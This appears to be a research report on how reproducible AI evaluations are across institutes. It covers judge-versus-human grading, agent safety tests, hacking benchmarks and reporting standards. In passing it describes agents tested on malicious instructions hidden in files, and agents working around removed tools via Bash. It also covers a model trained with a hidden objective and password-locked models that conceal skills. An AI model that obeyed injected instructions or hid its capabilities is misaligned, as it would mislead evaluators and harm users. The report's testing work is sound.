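| Within-evaluator variance | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Between-evaluator variance | 11.2 | 0.46 |
| Between-evaluator standard deviation (points) | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Before the debugging, differences between the institutes accounted for about 97% of the variance, so repeating the tests would have done little to reduce the spread. Comparing code removed most of it. The 0.7 is probably a little low, because the margins of error overstate how much a repeated test would vary. They allow for the selection of questions, which was the same at all three institutes. If each institute's results did not vary at all between repeats, the figure would be 0.9.

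Three evaluators are too few to show much about how widely evaluators in general disagree. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from three of them has a 95% interval that runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it. For the corrected scores, the interval is 0.5 to 5.5 points. For the original scores it starts at 1.8, so the two intervals overlap, and the evidence that the debugging helped is the fault itself, because the scores alone would not prove it. Chemists measuring a method's reproducibility usually recruit at least eight laboratories.

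The teams looked for faults because the scores disagreed, and they could see which score stood out. They would have had no reason to look for a bug that brought an institute's score closer to the others'. Agreement reached this way is good evidence that one fault is gone, but weaker evidence that the remaining scores are right.

### Ten languages and a single judge

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which the institutes translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran them on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and a third model judged whether each response was acceptable. Institute staff who knew the language then checked the third model's judgments.

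Because Singapore produced the responses, this was mostly a test of grading. Japan and Australia also ran the models separately in Japanese and Mandarin, using the same settings on slightly different systems, to see whether the systems affected the results. Comparing their scores with Singapore's could have measured reproducibility directly, but Vij and colleagues don't include that comparison in their main findings.

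People and the judge disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of responses. The rate was 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. It was at most 5% in the other four languages, including English.

Disagreements between the judge and the human annotators usually arose when a response began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. One user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human annotator rejected it because the tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

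In Japan's figures for one set of 400 prompts, given to both models, Japanese annotators found 111 of the 800 responses unacceptable. The judge flagged 52 of those and no others, so relying on it would have given a failure rate of 6.5% instead of 13.9%.

The true disagreement may be larger, because annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own. South Korea's team noted that the judge's output sometimes led a reviewer to reconsider. Japan recommended hiding the verdicts and the model's name in future.

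The human verdicts also varied. Korea's four reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. When a model unintentionally repeated a password in a Mandarin response, the Chinese annotator counted it as a successful attack, but the English annotator did not. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the differences between English and other languages to variation in what the models wrote, which leaves less than 20% to the people grading them.

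Sometimes the correct verdict depended on the country. Canada graded the Cantonese responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test for copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was lawful there. An institute in a country where the poem was still under copyright could correctly have judged the same response differently.

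The institutes had detailed annotation guides and had discussed the criteria at length. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) still concluded that the rubrics needed more work to control subjectivity.

The hacking tests in this exercise went more smoothly. The members agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved the time the pilot had spent reconciling outputs. The UK institute then ran Mistral Large on a French benchmark and on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks, and other members analysed the records. This was efficient, but because only one institute ran the model, the tests could not show whether a second would have got the same score.

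### Agents in nine languages

The third exercise tested agents instead of conversation. Agents are harder to grade because the evaluator has to follow a series of actions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The agents worked with simulated tools, such as email and banking functions, so no real money or data moved.

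Singapore ran two agents on these tasks and had two other models judge the results. An agent passed a harmful task by refusing it, and a harmless task by completing it without causing harm. For example, it might have to ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file, or ask which of two people with the same name should receive a message.

One judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%. These rates are well above those in the second exercise, but the organisers had also moved the judges' verdicts to a separate sheet so that they would not influence the annotators. Some of the increase may therefore come from more independent grading, and the rest from harder material and different models.

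Many disputes began with whether the task itself was harmful. Annotators disagreed about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe, and whether an assistant may send personal data to a doctor without removing names. Such disagreements can change a model's result, because a refusal passes if the request is harmful and fails if it is harmless.

In other cases the dispute was about the agent's conduct. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed them for partial compliance, while some judges passed them because the harm was incomplete. Annotators also handled doubtful cases differently, with some choosing pass or fail and others marking the task "not applicable".

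In Australia's results for Mandarin, one judge disagreed with people 34% of the time on fraud and 52% on leaks, and the other disagreed 45% and 65% of the time. Most of these rates are above the ranges in the main findings. Australia attributes the higher rates on leaks partly to tasks that people had marked "not applicable", which the main calculation leaves out.

The English results allow an unplanned comparison between institutes. Singapore ran each agent once in English, yet the stronger agent's pass rate is 57.1% in Canada's analysis, 59.5% in South Korea's and 60% in France's. Different annotations or rules for doubtful cases could explain this difference, which is only about four tasks. The gap is wider on the 25 harmless English tasks with no hidden instruction, where the weaker agent passed 28% (seven tasks) according to Japan and 12% (three tasks) according to Australia.

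Japan's detailed figures also show how disagreements can cancel out. Its results for one agent in English, converted from percentages to numbers of tasks, are below.

| Type of task | Tasks | Passed by people | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Harmless request, with a malicious instruction hidden in the material | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request that the agent could handle unsafely | 25 | 17 | 17 |
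| All | 156 | 88 | 88 |

People and the judge gave the agent the same overall pass rate, 56%. But the judge passed 15 more of the harmful requests and 15 fewer of the tasks with hidden instructions, so the two disagreed on at least 30 of the 156 tasks. An evaluator who relied on the judge would have reported the right overall pass rate but been wrong about the agent's main weakness. Seah and colleagues recommend reporting a separate pass rate for each type of task, and this result strongly supports doing so.

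Even a pass rate that everyone accepts can be misleading. The weaker agent leaked sensitive information less often in Farsi than in English, by about 8 points. Canada's annotators doubted that the agent was more careful in Farsi. They found many more failed attempts to use tools and suspected that the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in that language, in which case it would become less safe as its Farsi improved.

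### Shared settings in the hacking tests

The other half of the third exercise came closest to a controlled experiment on evaluation methods. UK AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They tested two open models, called E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks.

All three started from the same settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Bash commands and Python programs. Each then varied different settings, one at a time.

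| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost none |
| Extra instructions on how to reason | Not significant |
| Bash or Python tool removed | Not significant |
| Higher temperature | Model E declined, Model F did not |

The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings. Model E solved about 67% of Intercode attempts and 10% of Cybench attempts. Seah and colleagues also found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. (Their closing summary says that Model F was the one affected by temperature, but their analysis consistently points to Model E.)

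The institutes may have found smaller effects than other studies, such as the one that found a 15-point change on SWE-bench Verified, because they changed much less of the harness. They altered one part of the same basic harness, while the studies with large effects replaced the whole harness. When the institutes removed the Python tool, Python was still installed on the machine, and the agents soon began running it through the Bash tool. When the institutes removed the Bash tool, the agents ran Bash commands from Python.

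To work around the missing Python tool, Model E used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode, and Model F used 120 times as many. The token limit was high enough to cover most of this increase. With a tight limit, scores might have fallen sharply after the same change, so the finding that single tools hardly matter depends on how many tokens the models are allowed.

The models' limited ability is another likely reason. Neither could solve many Cybench tasks under any settings, so a better set-up could do little to help. Model E reached the token limit in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly raised its score because it kept repeating itself. Newer models made good use of extra tokens in UK AISI's later tests, which suggests that this result does not apply to them. UK AISI warns that larger changes or more capable models could produce different results.

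Some of the differences reported as not significant might still matter to an evaluator. On Intercode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5% to 62.0% with one set of added instructions and to 62.8% with another. Model F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with the second set. Single runs varied with a standard deviation of roughly 5 points, so the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Drops of 5 or 6 points are somewhat larger than chance would normally produce. The overall analysis pooled both models and both benchmarks, which could have diluted an effect confined to Intercode.

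### Faults in the test environment

The institutes also found that faults in the test environment hindered the agents. In about half of the Intercode runs that a language model scanned, the agent tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. Nearly all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks had problems with internet access.

Both models failed all ten attempts at one task, which required a file that the researchers could download with an ordinary browser but the agent's virtual machine could not reach. The instructions for another task referred the agent to "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", the file's real name, and this error directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

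A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults did not necessarily cause all of these failures, since a better agent could often have found another way. Still, the results suggest that the scores understate what the models could do, perhaps by different amounts.

Standardisation may hide such faults, since institutes that share code with a wrong file name will all record the same failures. Singapore's fault in the pilot was found because the other two institutes had different code. This is a good reason for at least one team in a joint test to build its own version of the test from a written description.

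Three institutes had run agents from the same starting point, so the exercise could have produced a better estimate than the pilot did of how much scores vary between evaluators. But in their written results, Seah and colleagues give scores by model and benchmark and do not list each institute's baseline side by side. Their main statistical model has terms for tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but none for the institute that ran the test. Readers therefore cannot check how consistent the scores were, although the baselines were intended to ensure consistent set-ups.

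Including the institute as a variable in the statistical model would have been a small change with a large benefit. Because each institute varied different settings, it would also have helped separate the effect of a setting from the effect of the institute that tested it.

### Comparison with proficiency testing

The network has since put much of its effort into written guidance. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it took its present name and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. NIST (2026) reports that discussions there produced a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations, and NAAIMES followed with guidance in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists further guidance, particularly on agents, as the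 next step and mentions no fourth joint test.

Older fields go further and use interlaboratory comparisons to check the laboratories themselves, which is called *proficiency testing*. An organiser might send several medical laboratories samples of blood serum with a known amount of glucose. The laboratories aren't told the amount. They analyse the samples as they would a patient's and report their results by a deadline. American rules forbid medical laboratories to compare results before then, and a laboratory that fails repeatedly can lose permission to perform the test.

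The organiser often converts each result into a score:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / allowed standard deviation

A z between −2 and 2 is normally acceptable, and one beyond 3 in either direction calls for action. Suppose an organiser had run the pilot's mathematics test this way, with an accepted value of 95.8% and an allowed standard deviation of 1 point. Singapore's original score would have had a z of −5.9, its corrected score 0.4, and the British score −1.0. The scheme would have flagged only the faulty score, without anyone comparing code, though finding the cause would have taken the same work.

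None of the network's exercises worked like this. The institutes knew which model and benchmark they were testing, and in the pilot their experts met every week during the tests. That was sensible for people learning to work together, but it makes the results better evidence of how well institutes agree when they help each other than of how they would do alone. The exercises also had no accepted value, and the 95.8% in the example is only the average of the corrected scores.

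An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 is probably the nearest thing to a blind sample in AI safety research. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. As in proficiency testing, the organisers knew the right answer and the teams did not, but this was a single experiment on methods of investigation, not a regular check on evaluators.

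The organiser of a scheme for evaluators could start by writing a program that poses as a model and returns prepared answers, of which exactly 70% are correct. Some answers would be long, some would use unusual wording, and some would arrive only after a retry. Any evaluator that reported a figure other than 70% would have a fault in its software. This test would probably have caught both causes of Singapore's low score, and it would cost very little.

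Prepared answers could also test graders, if the organiser included responses whose grades experts had already agreed on. Testing elicitation would require a real model with a known but concealed skill, because a program with fixed answers has no hidden ability that a better prompt could reveal. Researchers have trained models that show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. The organiser could measure the skill with the password, give evaluators the model but not the password, and see how much of the skill each of them recovered. This concealment may be easier or harder to overcome than the ordinary reasons a model underperforms, so doing well on this test would not guarantee good elicitation from other models.

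## Shared protocols and reporting records

Evaluators who compare code after a joint test can fix a fault only after it has changed a score. They can prevent some disagreements by agreeing beforehand on a *protocol*, the full set of procedures for running and scoring a test. They can also record what they did in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

### What a protocol fixes and leaves open

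Two evaluators running the same 198-question test can remove most of the reasons their scores differ by agreeing on one dated version of the model, one prompt, one token limit and one rule for extracting answers. But if their protocol doesn't name a provider, one may use the developer's servers while the other uses a company that cuts off long answers. If it has no rule for failed requests, one may rerun them while the other counts them as wrong.

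The government institutes had to decide how much to standardize when they wrote *Best Practice*, the guidance for third-party evaluators that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) completed in July 2026. *Best Practice* recommends scoring every model with the same criteria, rubrics and graders. It allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its ability. Two evaluators could therefore follow the guidance and still publish different scores because they chose different prompts, though their records would explain the difference.

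### Separate items for tuning and scoring

An evaluator who tries twenty prompts on a set of test items and reports the best score has partly fitted the prompt to those items. NAAIMES considers this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three separate sets: 2–5 items for exploring the model's behaviour by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for calculating the reported score. Evaluators don't look at this last set during tuning.

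The split makes scores less precise. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions is only about 50, so chance can produce much larger gaps between evaluators. The figures below assume a model that averages 80%, as in the earlier worked example.

| Questions behind the reported score, one run each | 95% limit on a chance gap (points) |
|---|---|
| All 198 | 4.3 |
| The same 50 for both evaluators | 8.6 |
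| A different random 50 for each evaluator | 14 |

NAAIMES tells evaluators to document how they divided the items. Evaluators who want to compare scores should also use the same division. The percentages are only a starting point, and a benchmark with thousands of items needs a much smaller share for tuning.

### Records and checks

NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full logs of each run, including everything the model read and wrote and every verdict from an AI judge. It also asks them to record the model version, provider, prompt templates, sampling settings, scoring rules and exact code version. Evaluators are also asked to label which runs were for debugging and which were final, and to note which settings they tried and dropped.

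NAAIMES also advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores or other evaluations, and investigating large discrepancies, because a provider may run a model badly. It suggests using the exploratory set for this check, but the tuning set would be better because 2–5 items are too few. On five questions, a properly run copy of a model that normally gets 80% right would miss at least two 26% of the time, while a badly run copy that gets 60% right would still answer at least four correctly 34% of the time.

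The guidance mainly covers capability tests with automatic grading. NAAIMES leaves out agent evaluations, safeguard tests, propensity evaluations, uplift studies and assessments that need subject experts. It also leaves out how to design new tests and interpret results. These limits are reasonable for a first document, but several of the largest disagreements, such as the 36-point difference between two harnesses on CORE-Bench, are in the excluded areas.

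### NIST's draft and the EU code

NAAIMES built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US agency released as a draft on 30 January 2026. NIST invited comments until 31 March, and NAAIMES was still citing the draft in July. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyse and report results. It is broader than the NAAIMES guidance because it includes agents and reporting, and it is written for developers and companies that use AI as well as for outside evaluators, though the NAAIMES guidance covers elicitation more fully.

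The similarity of the two documents is weak evidence that experts reached the same view independently. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the agency's efforts, including the draft. Both documents are voluntary. The agency has since started work on a type of test that NAAIMES excludes, and in November it requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about uplift studies.

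The EU's code of practice has more force, because developers who sign it commit to following it. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as NAAIMES notes. Internal validity means a result reflects what the evaluator set out to measure and not a flaw in the test. To apply the reproducibility requirement, a regulator has to decide how close a repeated score must be to the original, and a sensible margin depends on the number of questions and runs. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) argues that current evaluation software and reporting lack even the basic standardisation that reproducible risk assessment needs.

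### Inspect and Moonshot

Shared software can implement part of a protocol. Inspect, from UK AISI, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are open-source packages that include many public benchmarks. They standardise how an evaluator sends requests to a model, handles errors and logs results. An evaluator can replace one component, such as the grader, and keep the rest. According to NAAIMES, using such packages reduces the risk of mistakes in home-made code and makes tests easier for others to repeat.

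Two teams that both use Inspect can still run quite different tests, because each chooses its own prompt, token budget, provider and judge. Reports therefore need to give these settings as well as name the software. Changing the software can also change the results. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did worse in Inspect than in METR's own software.

### Missing settings in published results

Few published results include enough information for others to reproduce them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It checked whether each result was reported with the temperature and the maximum output length. For agent tests, it also checked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

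Good documentation of a test evidently doesn't lead evaluators to document their runs. MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test, has 26 of 28 descriptive fields (93%) filled in, compared with about 11% for the median benchmark in the collection. Yet of the 5,079 MMLU-Pro results the collection held in June 2026, 4,975 (98%) lacked at least one of the two settings.

Across the collection, at least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and none of the agent results recorded the plan or the limits. Reuel and colleagues also found 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported. On average, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%. The EU code addresses developers, who may keep fuller records than they publish or show them to regulators in private.

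The 98% figure may be somewhat too high, because the collection draws mainly on leaderboards and standard log files and could miss a temperature that appears only in a paper's appendix. But the check doesn't require a result to list the provider, the hardware or the prompt, so the 104 MMLU-Pro results that passed may not be repeatable either.

### Why only six models diverged

Reuel and colleagues flagged only six models for which organisations' MMLU-Pro scores diverged, despite the missing settings. That count depends heavily on the threshold for flagging a model and on how many models the researchers could compare, so it is weak evidence that the settings hardly matter.

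They flag a model when its highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points for accuracy. They use the same threshold for every benchmark, regardless of how much scores vary by chance. On MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, a 2-point gap is more than chance would normally produce, but it goes unflagged. On a test with 30 problems, two changed answers are enough to cross the threshold.

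Of the 401 models, 166 had results from at least two organisations. Six out of 166 is under 4%, but the software probably compared far fewer than 166 models. It compares scores only if they have the same metric name, and it stores HELM's MMLU-Pro scores as "COT correct" and some other organisations' scores as "accuracy".

The figures for the whole collection support this explanation. Reuel and colleagues report 181 groups of comparable scores from several organisations, of which 94 (52%) diverged. If all 166 MMLU-Pro models were among those groups and only six of them diverged, there would be just 15 other groups, so at most 21 groups could have diverged. Because 94 did, at most 93 of the 166 models can have been included, again assuming that only six diverged.

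The 52% is also unreliable, since some of the gaps may come from matching errors. When the researchers checked the software, it identified 98% of model names correctly but only 77% of benchmark names and 87% of metric names. Their example of divergence on MMLU-Pro is Llama 3.2, which has a score of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. But Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two scores may belong to different models.

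These data therefore don't give a usable rate of disagreement. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so it is rarely possible to check for disagreement. When several parties had reported scores, the gap could be large. For example, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

### A rerun of HELM results

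Rerunning a test is a more direct check on its records. Batzner and colleagues maintain a public store of evaluation results in a common format, which can hold the prompt, output and score for every item. They reran three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on fourteen benchmarks from Stanford's HELM. The questions matched for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, and for these the team compared each item's score with the official one. They traced several mismatches to their causes.

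| Benchmark | Mismatch | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-Matching | None of the 1,000 questions were the same | A newer version of a data-processing library put the rows in a different order, so the same random seed selected different questions |
| SyntheticReasoning-Natural | Pythia's official answers were empty and scored zero; the rerun scored low but above zero | The official answers began with a line break, where the software cut them off; the two runs also used different servers |
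| WikiFact | 92–93% of item scores were the same for each model | Random sampling; the official records also kept one answer per question where the rerun kept five |
| Several others | Smaller differences, mostly for Pythia | Unknown, possibly differences in how the servers ran the model |

Entity-Matching shows that a careful record can still fail. A rerun had the same test recipe, input files, random seed and 1,000 question numbers as the official run, but the software selected different questions, so the results could not be matched by number. Batzner and colleagues instead matched a digital fingerprint of each question and its correct answer. When they installed the library versions from the time of the official run, the software selected the official questions again.

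Much of the agreement on WikiFact could be due to chance. If a model got a random 4% of questions right on each run, two runs would give the same score on about 92% of questions (0.04² + 0.96²), and Cohen's kappa would be 0. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Reports of per-item agreement should include the average score, so readers can calculate how much agreement to expect by chance.

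### Copied scores in developers' reports

Developers often mix protocols within a single comparison. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, randomly sampled from the 64 eligible reports linked from a widely used model library. Eight developers reran the competing models under one set-up, as Mistral did for Mistral 7B. In 22 reports, some or all of the competitors' scores came from other reports. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation.

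A copied score reflects someone else's prompt, harness and grader. If a developer lists its own model at 74% beside a copied 71% for a rival, the three-point gap may come from the models or from how they were tested. Developers sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run the rival model, but they can easily mark which scores are copied.

Türkoğlu mainly studied whether developers test the design features they present as new, so these counts are a side result. Two AI models coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and no person has checked the coding. The first two agreed fairly well on the items used here, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.88. The sample leaves out 80 model designs that have no linked paper. These are the least documented, so practice across the library may be worse.

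### Leaked questions and hazardous details

Some information is unsafe to publish. Test questions about weapons can help people build them, and a detailed account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards helps other attackers. Publishing test questions also risks contamination.

Canada's AI safety institute discusses these risks in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department, ISED. The institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible by default and to withhold specific details where necessary. A developer may need the full account of a weakness to fix it, and trusted government bodies can receive sensitive material under controls. The public would get a description of how the evaluator made and validated the dataset, perhaps with invented examples.

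This justifies withholding questions and attack methods, but it can't explain most of the missing settings. Publishing a temperature or token limit wouldn't reveal any questions or help an attacker, and MMLU-Pro's questions are already public.

ISED proposes detecting contamination by keeping some test items private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private items. If a model scores 85% on 400 public items and 70% on 100 equally difficult private ones, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points and is strong evidence of contamination. A 5-point gap could easily be chance, so a small private set will detect only severe cases. ISED favours withholding a large proportion of items, because developers can use published ones to generate similar items for training, but it does not specify the exact amount.

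Private items also prevent other evaluators from repeating the test. One response is for a trusted body to test every model itself. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* describes a voluntary scheme of this kind, which was due to start in the summer of 2026 with a limited number of models. NIST warned against reading too much into the early results. Central testing makes scores comparable between models, but an error in the central body's grading could go unnoticed unless a second body has the same items.

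Standard forms carry a different risk. ISED warns that rigid rules could encourage developers to game them. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a complete form as proof of a good evaluation, although a form can be complete and accurate even when the test was poor.

### The cost of a full protocol

NAAIMES acknowledges that small evaluators may lack the resources to follow all of the guidance, but does not say which parts they should do first. France's institute, INESIA, has published advice for evaluators in this position, which UK AISI summarises. It advises them to establish first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it. It then recommends starting with light tests, going deeper only if those show a signal, and stating the limitations.

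Some parts of a protocol cost much more than others. Recording settings and keeping logs is almost free because packages such as Inspect save them automatically, so lack of money is a poor reason for missing records. It is a good reason for wide error bars, since repeated runs are expensive for agents. UK AISI's hacking tasks with a large token budget average about $10 per attempt. At that price, thirteen runs of a 40-task evaluation would cost roughly $5,200 per model. For short questions, Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating a typical result costs about $1, including an AI judge, though they consider their estimates far too low overall.

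A first test with few attempts can itself cause evaluators to disagree. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time, all ten attempts in a test will fail 35% of the time. If two evaluators each make ten attempts and investigate further only after a success, they will reach different decisions about whether to continue in about 45% of cases. An evaluator who stops after such a test should report how high a success rate it could have missed.

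### Errors in shared software

Shared software can give every evaluator the same wrong answer. Suppose ten evaluators write their own code and each has a 10% chance of a serious fault. On average one score will be wrong, and it will probably stand out from the others. If all ten use one package with a 2% chance of a fault, wrong scores are rarer overall, but a fault will give all ten evaluators the same wrong score.

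The HELM rerun shows how such an error could spread. Pythia's official score on SyntheticReasoning-Natural was zero because the software had deleted its answers, so anyone who copied that score would have wrongly recorded a failure of the model. The error came to light because the rerun used different servers. Similarly, users noticed the MMLU scoring problem in 2023 because Meta's published score came from different code.

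Open code helps because anyone can inspect it, but at least one evaluator should still write its own code from the protocol, as in a joint test. A quicker check is to rerun a small sample of items in a second package and compare the results item by item.

### Adoption and effect

There is much less evidence that these measures reduce disagreement than that organisations have adopted them. The network's ten members (nine countries and the EU) have agreed on common guidance. METR has moved its tests to Inspect, three evaluators have used the AEF-1 checklist, and contributors have added more than 200,000 results to the store that Batzner and colleagues maintain. UK AISI predicts that the network's guidance will make evaluations more comparable.

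The evidence that shared protocols and reporting records help comes from individual fixes. In the pilot, exchanging code and logs brought Singapore's mathematics score close to the American score, well before the guidance existed. In the HELM rerun, restoring the old library versions brought back the official questions, so a record of those versions would have prevented the mismatch. Neither case shows how much a full protocol reduces disagreement among evaluators who work separately.

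Existing results can't easily show whether these records help. Evaluators who record their settings may also be more careful in other ways, so closer agreement among them would not prove that the records helped. Also, only 104 MMLU-Pro results have both settings recorded.

A controlled experiment could separate the two. An organiser would give every evaluator the same model and benchmark, randomly assign half of them to follow a detailed protocol, and let the others use their normal methods. If the protocol halved the standard deviation of the scores, the organiser would need about 20 evaluators in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many is feasible for a cheap question-and-answer test but would be difficult for agent evaluations, which fewer organisations can run.
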